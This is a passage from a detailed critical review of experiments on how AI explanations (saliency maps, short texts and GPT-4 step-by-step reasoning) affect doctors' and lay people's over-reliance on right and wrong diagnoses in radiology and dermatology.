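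Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. For every X-ray the AI proposed one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The blocks differed in what came with the proposal:

- nothing (the prediction-only condition)
- a saliency map
- a short text
- both the map and the text

The order of the blocks was random, and each X-ray appeared equally often in all four conditions. The AI was right for 70% of the X-rays in every condition. Each participant therefore saw wrong advice about six times per block, which gives roughly 510 decisions on wrong advice in each condition. That is enough to detect a change of about ten points in over-reliance, assuming the decisions are independent. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice itself helped.

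The same neural network had classified all the images, but participants believed they were working with four different AI systems. This deception stopped them from carrying an opinion of one system over to the next, and let the researchers see whether the form of an explanation changes how accurate an AI seems.

After choosing a finding, the network took the image and that finding as input and wrote the kind of sentence a radiologist might write to justify it, with details such as location, size and severity. It had learned to do this from sentences in real radiology reports. These texts are self-explanations in the sense used earlier, although they are much shorter than the narratives that language models now write. If the network wrongly chose pneumonia, it still wrote a justification for pneumonia.

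The saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, a standard method that estimates how much each region of the image raised the network's score for the chosen finding. The coloured patches are coarse because the network represents the image as a grid of only 7 by 7 regions at the stage where it chooses the finding. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who had evaluated such maps, is quoted in The Decoder warning that they are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

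### Right or wrong advice, good or poor reasons

An AI can give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had already studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 136 people of varying expertise identified birds. A related paper by the same group, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gives the example of an AI that misidentifies an American goldfinch but correctly describes a small yellow bird with black and white wings. According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations lowered accuracy in the bird experiment, particularly among non-experts. The summary also describes a later experiment on architectural styles, in which incorrect written explanations also left people worse at the task once the AI's help was removed.

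Kayser and colleagues measured the correctness of explanations on a scale from 1 to 7 instead of simply dividing them into correct and incorrect. Three experienced radiologists judged whether each proposed finding was present and rated each text, map and combination. If they thought the finding was present, they rated how correctly the explanation accounted for it. If they thought it was absent, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed to image features that would be relevant to it. A text that supports a wrong diagnosis can therefore score well, for example by accurately describing hazy patches in both lungs, which can come from bleeding but also from an infection.

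The ratings measure factual correctness, not faithfulness. An explanation could receive a 7 even if the network had based its choice on something else.

The researchers then split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations. They illustrate each with a case from the experiment:

| | Poorly rated explanation | Well rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | **Revealing:** the AI wrongly suggests atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the poor explanation helps clinicians notice | **Misleading:** the AI wrongly suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the good explanation leads clinicians to agree |
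| AI is right | **Confusing:** the AI correctly identifies aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but the poor explanation lowers accuracy | **Convincing:** the AI correctly identifies pneumonia, and the good explanation brings high accuracy, especially as text |

The error-spotting prediction depends on wrong advice coming with worse reasons. In this study, explanations for wrong advice did have much lower ratings on average. But the study doesn't show how often this would happen in a hospital, because the researchers picked 80 of the 160 rated cases partly to spread the ratings evenly.

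### What the explanations did to accuracy

Over all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who read only a text explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those given both text and a saliency map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given only the map. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants were more accurate with text alone, by 5.7 points over the combination and 6.6 points over the map.

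Both results would be expected if people simply agree with the AI more when its explanation is written. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text explanations and 63.8% on average with the other types. A rough calculation shows why this had so little effect on overall accuracy. If text raised agreement with wrong advice by about 7 points, the overall figures imply that it raised agreement with right advice by about 2. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, that adds about 1.5 correct decisions per 100 and removes about 2. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same changes in agreement would make text look slightly beneficial.

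The combination of map and text did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning good reasons for right advice or poor reasons for wrong advice. In these cases its accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with the prediction alone, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with a map alone. The researchers' statistical model put accuracy with text alone at 76.5%, so the combination reached about 84% and the bare prediction about 77%. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the combination's gain as 4.3 points, without explaining the difference.)

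When explanation and advice did not match, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with the combination, a borderline result, and by 4.9 points with saliency maps. This makes the gain less useful in practice, because a hospital cannot limit the combination to cases where explanation and advice match without knowing whether the AI is right.

### The format people liked best

After the last block, participants ranked the four supposed AI systems. The system with text explanations had the best average rank, at 1.85, followed by the combination at 2.05, the bare prediction at 2.98 and the saliency map at 3.11. Slightly more people ranked the combination first (40.0%) than the text (38.9%), but more also ranked it third or last. Text scored highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about, and participants also rated it the most useful explanation when judging individual cases.

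The doctors also thought that the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Only the presentation differed, so this is a fairly clear case of inflated trust. A hospital that chose between these systems by asking its doctors would pick the one with text, even though the doctors in the study did worst with text when the advice was wrong.

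Ratings from individual cases suggest why maps may expose errors better than text does. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they found saliency maps more useful the lower the radiologists had rated the maps. There was no such pattern for text. The difference may arise because a bad map is easy to recognise. If the AI proposes pneumonia and the coloured patch lies over the patient's shoulder, a medical student can see that the map is wrong. To check a sentence about an opacity at the base of the left lung, the student has to look for the opacity in the image and decide whether it is there.

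Participants do not seem to have done much of this checking. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds per case with the prediction alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a written explanation and 43.1 with both. The roughly seven extra seconds for a written explanation included the time needed to read it, and participants spent no more time on poor explanations than on good ones.

Other evidence gives less reason to rely on images to expose AI errors. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which some of the AI models were deliberately biased. The explanations showed that a model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help clinicians recover from the bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that 457 clinicians took part and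 that biased advice with explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. They were diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure, which is harder than judging one proposed finding.

Saliency maps may also do little when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with saliency maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not significant.

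### How strong the evidence of over-reliance is

Kayser and colleagues conclude that text on its own leads to over-reliance. Showing this requires comparing text with the prediction-only condition, but the two results they report for wrong advice as a whole compare text with other explanations. Suppose that people reject 50% of wrong advice when they see only the prediction. A six-point gap between text and maps could then mean either that text does harm, lowering this rate to 44% while maps change nothing, or that text has no effect and maps raise the rate to 56%.

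One result does use the right comparison, between a text and no explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was well rated, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they read a text than if they saw no explanation. This is the paper's most direct evidence that written reasons persuade people to accept mistakes, but it rests on few decisions. Only 24 of the 80 X-rays had wrong advice, and most explanations of wrong advice had low ratings, so at most about a dozen X-rays can have had both wrong advice and a well rated text. About 21 participants read each text, which gives at most about 250 decisions, while detecting a ten-point rise reliably takes about 385 per group. Effects that reach significance in samples this small tend to be overestimates.

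The comparison also has a technical flaw because its two sides may not contain exactly the same X-rays. X-rays in the prediction-only condition had no explanation to rate, so the researchers classed them by the average rating of the other three versions. An X-ray with a good heat map and a poor written explanation could therefore count as "well explained" in the prediction-only condition but not in the text condition.

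A related problem is that their statistical model lets a text's effect vary with its rated quality and with whether the advice was right, but otherwise treats the effect as the same for every X-ray. One or two unusually convincing sentences among the dozen could therefore produce much of the effect, and the reported uncertainty would not fully reflect this.

Four conditions and several ways of dividing the cases produce many comparisons, so some differences will look significant by chance. Kayser and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025, the second below 0.005, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. A result counts as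 significant if its p-value, or any p-value ranked after it, meets its own threshold.

Some effects were no longer significant after this correction. The researchers name only one effect that survived, the gain from combining map and text when explanation and advice matched, which had an uncorrected p-value below 0.005. For all the results that point to over-reliance on text, the uncorrected p-values were reported only as below 0.05. These results may still be real, and the researchers had registered their study in advance, which limits their ability to pick favourable analyses. But the evidence that text causes over-reliance is weaker than the evidence that adding a map to the text can help.

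The answer key was also uncertain, because the three radiologists behind it agreed only moderately on whether findings were present. Their kappa scores were between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used the majority view and dropped cases in which one radiologist saw a definite finding and another saw none. Any mistakes left in the key would probably make differences between the conditions harder to detect.

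### An older text generator and newer results

The network that wrote the texts follows a design from 2022. It recognised findings with an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers deliberately studied an imperfect system, but this limits how far the result applies to current models. A modern language model can write longer and more fluent justifications, which might persuade doctors more, but it can also describe an image in more detail, which gives them more statements to check. The 2024 result doesn't show which of these matters more.

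Some later studies had results similar to those of Kayser and colleagues. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, for example, neutral explanations made lay people follow the AI more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 online participants judged the prices of used cars, explanations also made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right, but the text improved accuracy, as it can when the AI is usually right. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists' risk of following a wrong suggestion depended on the format of the text.

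The used-car experiment is also relevant to the advice to combine text with a map. Its AI assessed each car from photographs and from technical specifications, and some participants could see both assessments. These participants followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. A doctor who sees a map and a text point to the same part of a lung may be reassured in the same way. In the X-ray experiment, a single network produced both, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers would be.

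## Radiologists and three formats of language-model advice

The best evidence that written reasoning helps experts comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 fully qualified US radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients, either alone or with one of three kinds of text from GPT-4. Those who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, and the researchers concluded that such reasoning helps doctors notice the AI's errors. Kayser and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about short written explanations of chest X-rays. The radiologists became much more accurate with step-by-step reasoning, but the results for cases where GPT-4's advice was wrong give little sign that the gain came from noticing more errors.

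### One patient, three texts

The cases came from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a public series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case has a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The original puzzles are multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis, and only a fully correct one counted. They averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups for all cases: 24 worked without AI, 24 read a "standard" answer, 30 read a list of five possible diagnoses and 23 read step-by-step reasoning.

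One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for years. According to the description, scans had found a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and diseased bone in the spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the middle layer of the eye. Spitzer and colleagues reproduce GPT-4's text about her in each format.

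| Format | Average length over the 20 cases | GPT-4's text about this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 63 words | Repeats the scan findings and concludes that she has metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma |
| List | 209 words | Ranks metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with a sentence or two for or against each |
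| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | Names metastatic melanoma of the eye, goes through six groups of supporting findings and restates the conclusion |

In this case, the standard answer gives reasons in two of its three sentences, although the paper's abstract calls it an output "without explanation". The researchers also rated explanations in this format as correct or incorrect, as they did for the other two. The experiment therefore compares long explanations with short or missing ones.

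The list is also a written explanation, and on average the longest of the three. Spitzer and colleagues describe it as lacking explicit reasoning for each option, but the example list gives a reason for every one. That list doesn't mention melanoma, so a radiologist who trusted it would have missed the right diagnosis. The formats differed in their answers as well as their explanations, which matters for interpreting the results.

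The step-by-step text is less a record of reasoning than its name suggests. Chain of thought, the technique behind it, originally meant having a language model write intermediate steps before its answer, which often improves the answer. In the melanoma case, GPT-4 named the disease in its first sentence and then listed the reasons. Because it writes text in order, those reasons cannot have helped it reach the diagnosis. GPT-4 put one of them under the heading "Pathological Confirmation" but gave no laboratory result, only the fact that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. All the findings in the text were already in the written description, so the radiologist could check them quickly but learned nothing new about the image.

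### Gains in accuracy

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning vs no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Reasoning vs standard answer | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Reasoning vs list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |
| Standard answer vs no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List vs no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |

A gain of 12.2 points means that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning correctly diagnosed about 2.4 more of the 20 patients, on average, than those without AI. This gain combines the effect of the AI's advice with that of the written reasoning. The closest estimate of what the longer text adds is the 7.2-point gain over the standard answer, which is the least certain of the three gains for reasoning (p = 0.040). Four groups allow six comparisons, and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction would require the third-smallest of the six p-values to be below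 0.025. The other two gains would easily pass this correction.

Spitzer and colleagues report many further checks, and reasoning performed best in most of them. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience, specialisation and IT skills, its gain over no AI was 15.1 points. Its reported advantage over the standard answer was 7.0 points and no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.081). However, the paper gives the same difference and p-value for a comparison with the no-AI group, so one of the two is probably mislabelled. Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers reduced the gap between reasoning and the standard answer to 2.5 points, but length is so closely tied to format that this figure is hard to interpret.

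Radiologists also benefited when they judged cases from their own subspecialty. The reasoning format raised their accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI, and the standard answer raised it by 7.9 points, which fell just short of statistical significance.

The sample has some weaknesses. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, and the researchers excluded 11 who failed an attention check and 2 duplicate entries. If one format drove away more of the less motivated radiologists than another, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The participants also worked online without supervision on cases whose answers are public. Some in the no-AI group said that they had used the internet, though none reported using a language model. (The article dates the experiment to late 2025, but a preprint from March 2025, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models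 on Diagnostic Decisions*, already gives the same results, so the year is probably an error.)

GPT-4 might have seen the public cases during training. To check, the researchers cut off each description at several points and had GPT-4 continue it. The continuations barely resembled the originals, which suggests that GPT-4 had not memorised the descriptions, although it could still have learned some of the answers. Prior exposure to the answers would affect the comparison with the no-AI group more than the comparisons between formats, since all the advice came from the same model.

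### Following right and wrong diagnoses

If reading the AI's reasoning helps radiologists catch its errors, they should follow its wrong diagnoses less often. Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following the AI when the two diagnoses matched. When the AI listed five diagnoses, they compared the radiologist's diagnosis with the first. They also split the results by whether the AI's explanation was correct.

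| Share of diagnoses that radiologists followed | Standard answer | List | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of those in standard short answers, and 63% to 80% of those at the top of a list. The researchers take the difference between reasoning and the list as evidence that reasoning supports critical evaluation, but reasoning did not visibly reduce over-reliance compared with the short answers. LMU Munich's press release *Medical diagnoses* (2026) warns that short answers can also foster misplaced confidence in the AI. The experiment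 does not support this warning, since over-reliance was about as low with short answers as with reasoning.

The figures are too imprecise to show that the two formats are equally safe. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases in the standard format and in four with reasoning. The 24 radiologists in the standard group therefore made 120 decisions on wrong advice and followed it in about 34. The 23 in the reasoning group made 92 such decisions and followed the advice in about 28. Even if all these decisions were independent, the true effect of reasoning could range from 10 percentage points less over-reliance to 14 points more. Reliably detecting a rise in over-reliance from 30% to 40% would take about 350 decisions in each group.

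Reasoning did seem to help when the diagnosis was right. The group sizes and published percentages imply that radiologists followed about 89% of right diagnoses with the standard answer and 92% with reasoning. Sensitivity (*d′*), a signal-detection measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, was about 1.8 with the standard answer, 1.9 with reasoning, and at most 0.8 with the list. Radiologists were also slightly more inclined to accept advice with reasoning than with the standard answer.

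Comparing correct and flawed explanations is another way to test the error-spotting account. Radiologists who check the AI's reasoning closely should become more doubtful when they find a mistake. Yet when the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it at least as often with flawed step-by-step reasoning as with correct reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues also observe that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect. The radiologists may have judged the diagnosis mainly against their own reading of the case. They may also have noticed the flaws and recognised that the diagnosis was right anyway.

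The researchers suggest that one possible reason for the high over-reliance on lists is that seeing five named options makes a doctor less likely to think of a sixth. They cite 1978 work by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People tended to overlook causes that were missing from the diagram. The step-by-step texts each contained an argument for a single diagnosis, which may have left radiologists freer to consider others when the argument seemed weak.

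However, the wrong diagnoses differed between formats. The first item on the list was wrong in seven cases, and in at least three of these the step-by-step text gave the right answer. Some of the agreement with the list may also be coincidental, since a radiologist who independently wrote "metastatic carcinoma" for the melanoma patient would count as having followed it. The published breakdown leaves out the no-AI group, so it can't show how often this happened. The gap between the list and the other formats is probably too large for coincidence to explain fully, but its true size is unknown.

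### One more right answer out of 20

GPT-4's own accuracy also depended on the format. In the standard format, its diagnosis was right in 15 of the 20 cases (75%), and with step-by-step reasoning it was right in 16 (80%). In the list format, the first diagnosis was right in 13 cases (65%), and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 16. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning therefore had better advice to follow, as well as a different kind of explanation.

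The difference between 75% and 80% is far from statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 generally diagnoses better when it writes out its reasoning. But the difference still matters here, because all 23 radiologists in the reasoning group saw the same 20 texts, which included one more correct diagnosis, and most of the radiologists followed it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. As in the break-even formula, final accuracy is the share of cases in which radiologists follow a right diagnosis plus the share in which they replace a wrong one with the right answer. The first share was 75% × 89% = 67% with the standard answer and 80% × 92% = 74% with reasoning. This 7-point gap is about the whole difference between the groups, so the second share must have been about the same in both. If GPT-4 had been right in only 15 cases with reasoning too, the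 first share would have been 75% × 92% = 69%, and the gap 2 to 3 points. By this estimate, the additional right answer accounts for more than 4 of the 7 points. The correct figure is somewhat lower, because some radiologists would have diagnosed that patient correctly despite wrong advice.

The calculation also slightly supports the error-spotting account. The reasoning group had four wrong diagnoses to correct instead of five, so an equal contribution means it corrected a slightly larger share. With so few cases, and different ones in each group, chance could easily produce this difference.

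Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the problem with a logistic regression that adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Reasoning still had an advantage, with a coefficient of 0.504 over the standard answer (95% interval 0.094 to 0.914) and 1.014 over the list (0.646 to 1.383). These coefficients are differences in log-odds, so the odds of a correct diagnosis with reasoning were about 1.7 times the odds with the standard answer and 2.8 times the odds with the list. A factor of 1.7 would raise a radiologist's accuracy from 70% with the standard answer to about 79% with reasoning.

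This is the strongest reply to the objection, and it makes the AI's accuracy less likely to explain everything. But the regression estimates one average effect for each format, across right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether radiologists became better at catching errors. Following 92% of right diagnoses instead of 89% multiplies the odds of following them by about 1.5, which is most of the adjusted advantage. Adjusting for the explanation's correctness is also questionable, because a longer text has more room for mistakes. The adjusted estimate leaves out the harm from those mistakes, even though the format itself may have introduced them.

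The researchers also looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases. The researchers correctly object that this analysis leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference to radiologists' decisions. It leaves them out deliberately, because in those cases one format gave better advice than another. The result is still only weak evidence against reasoning, because it rests on fewer cases and because a case that GPT-4 gets right in every format may be too easy for the text to matter.

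Finally, they reply that they let accuracy vary on purpose, because a hospital that asks for reasoning will also get whatever diagnoses come with it. This is reasonable for a hospital choosing a prompt for GPT-4, and the 7.2 points are the relevant estimate. But they are much weaker evidence on whether reading the reasons improves a doctor's judgement. A future experiment could separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the diagnoses' accuracy by generating one step-by-step text per case and showing half of the radiologists the full text and the other half only its final diagnosis.

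GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so they would have done even better by copying its answers. The radiologists who saw reasoning were right in roughly 74% to 80% of cases. They rejected about 8% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses and did not fix enough of its wrong ones to make up for this.

### Better rationales for wrong diagnoses

A later study directly examined how the quality of the written reasons affects radiology readers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the work, which Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital published in August 2026. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with diagnoses and rationales from two language models. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right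 27% of the time.

When a rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a right diagnosis (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71), which matches the persuasion prediction. For example, the first ratio would lower a rejection rate of 10% to about 8%, and the second would raise an acceptance rate of 30% to about 42%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in the front of her chest wall. The AI suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted this diagnosis, but she had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In another case, three of the five readers first gave a wrong diagnosis for a man with diabetes and a cough. After reading an excellent rationale for the correct diagnosis, a fungal infection called mucormycosis, all five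 chose it.

Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong diagnoses (odds ratio 0.54), as were more confident readers (0.80). Greater expertise may partly explain why the qualified radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment resisted most wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, while the doctors and students who read chest X-rays seemed easier to persuade. But the tasks and texts also differed, and 10 readers are too few to say much about experts in general.

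Song's team did not randomly vary the quality of the rationales, so the association between rationale quality and accepting wrong diagnoses may not be causal. When a wrong diagnosis fits most of the findings, it is easier to write a good rationale for it, and the diagnosis is also easier to believe without one.

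## Skin disease: primary care doctors compared with lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Lay people followed a language model's text whether the AI was right or wrong, while wrong advice did not measurably lower the physicians' accuracy. This difference is consistent with expertise protecting readers against wrong advice, as Song's chest-imaging study suggests. But the physicians had a much harder task, and they got so few cases right on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy.

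### Two tasks and four displays

The lay people read a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), such as asymmetry and an irregular border. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The physicians saw 12 photographs without patient history and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. At least ten of the 12 showed atopic dermatitis (a common eczema), pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells in the skin). Another 320 participants, all medical students, did the same task as the physicians.

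The advice came from image classifiers that the researchers had trained. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was wrong on exactly two of the 12 shown to each lay person and about 2.5 of the 12 shown to each physician, without altering any predictions. The AI was therefore right 83% of the time for lay people, close to their classifier's real accuracy of 85%. For physicians, it was right about 79% of the time, although their classifier averaged only 48% on the four main diseases.

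Each participant saw one of four displays throughout:

- the predicted diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it
- a Grad-CAM heat map, the same kind of saliency map as in the chest X-ray experiment
- three similar photographs of the condition that the AI had predicted
- a few bullet points of text from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images

The first display is the prediction-only condition. The preprint mentions a confidence figure only for this display. If the others lacked one, any difference between the text and prediction-only conditions could be partly due to the missing confidence figure.

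GPT-4V received the photograph and the diagnosis from a separate classifier, and was prompted to justify the diagnosis as briefly as possible. It had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so the text was neither a retelling nor a self-explanation. Because the prompt presented the diagnosis as settled, GPT-4V produced reasons for the wrong diagnosis when the classifier was wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The explanations were bullet points, which lack the connected structure of a full narrative, so the experiment tests short written reasons.

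A second random split determined whether participants first answered with or without the AI's advice. The human-first groups gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the advice and could revise both. The AI-first groups saw the advice with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered after the advice had disappeared. The main results compare answers before and after the advice, so they come from the human-first groups.

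### Lay people followed the text in both directions

AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from people mistaking fewer ordinary moles for cancer. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on ordinary moles (95% interval 9.1 to 13.2) but by only 0.5 points on melanomas (−1.2 to 2.3).

| Display | Change in accuracy, all cases (95% interval) | AI right | AI wrong |
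|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 (2.3 to 7.3) | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.4 (2.8 to 8.1) | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 (5.3 to 10.1) | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so lower accuracy when the advice was wrong means more over-reliance. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, the text made lay people follow right advice 4.8 points more often and wrong advice 6.5 points more often, as the persuasion prediction implies. Overall accuracy was still about 3 points higher with the text because the AI was usually right, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

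By the break-even formula, the text would do these lay people more harm than good if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. If following wrong advice did five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which is conceivable when the mistake is a missed melanoma, the break-even accuracy would be 87%, higher than this AI's accuracy.

The evidence for the two-way effect is moderate. After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, the text's advantage on right advice was 5.1 points (−2.4 to 12.6) and its disadvantage on wrong advice was 6.2 points (−13.7 to 1.3), so neither is significant on its own. Together they are. The text widened the gap between the changes on right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (1.0 to 21.6). (Another analysis in the preprint puts this widening at 4.8 points, which does not fit the group averages.)

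Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often it cited real warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case the classifier mistook an abnormal but benign mole for a melanoma, and the text supported the mistake by citing the mole's asymmetry. A dermatologist would know that benign moles can be asymmetrical too, but someone who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would check the mole, see that it was asymmetrical and accept the wrong diagnosis.

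Lay people also found vague or generic text more convincing, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT article on the published version. In a related analysis in the preprint, three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each explanation was, and the researchers classed an explanation as low quality if its average on either rating was below 3 out of 5. When the AI was right, low-quality text raised accuracy by about 11 points more than low-quality heat maps and 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar photographs.

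The preprint's regression also allows a comparison of poor text with good text. When the AI was right, poor text raised accuracy by nearly 10 points more than good text did, and when the AI was wrong, both lowered it by about the same amount. The preprint gives no uncertainty interval for these differences. They may also partly reflect the photographs, because text quality varied with the photograph. When a mole has little for GPT-4V to describe, people may also be less sure about it and readier to change their minds.

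When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. A patient who reads a fluent but wrong explanation may therefore see little reason to check the answer.

### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

Without the AI's advice, the physicians listed the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and anywhere among their three in 16.1%. They had to name a disease from a single photograph, which helps explain the low figures. With the AI's advice, the two figures rose to about 33% and 60%.

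| Display | Change in accuracy of first diagnosis (95% interval) | Change in share with right diagnosis among three (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 (35.2 to 54.8) |
| Heat map | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 (39.2 to 58.4) |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 (33.3 to 54.3) |
| Text | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 (27.5 to 46.3) |

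Physicians did best with the prediction alone when only their first diagnosis was counted, and with heat maps when all three were counted. They did worst with text explanations on both measures. They scored 8.1 points lower with text than with the prediction alone, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher.

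When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0 to 2 points, depending on the display, and none of these changes was significant. This is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors, because accuracy can only fall in cases where the physician was initially right. Even if all 153 physicians had answered before seeing the advice, they would have judged about 380 cases with wrong advice. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 44 of them, or 11 per display. The real numbers were smaller because many physicians were in the AI-first groups.

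In all the other cases, a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy, so the experiment could miss most of the over-reliance it was meant to detect. The physicians' typed answers would show how often they adopted the AI's mistakes, but the preprint reports only whether the answers were right.

The physicians were also reluctant to accept good advice. If wrong advice had no effect on them, the averages imply that when the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first in only about 38% of cases and listed it somewhere in about 70%. Copying the AI would have given them an accuracy of about 79%. Reluctance to follow any advice would protect them from some of the AI's errors even if they couldn't spot them. In signal detection terms, this would be a bias towards rejection.

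Wrong advice did mislead doctors in other experiments, including the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study and the clinicians who worked with deliberately biased models. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave five junior specialists a language model's advice on difficult hormone disorders. Where the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, the specialists corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but they sometimes also adopted the AI's mistakes.

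### What changed between preprint and publication

In the preprint's results, the physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. The abstract, however, describes them as benefiting "irrespective of AI accuracy", which sounds as if even wrong advice helped them. Zewe's summary of the published version is closer to the data. It reports that clinicians were not misled by wrong advice, performed best with only a prediction, and gained least from the language model's text.

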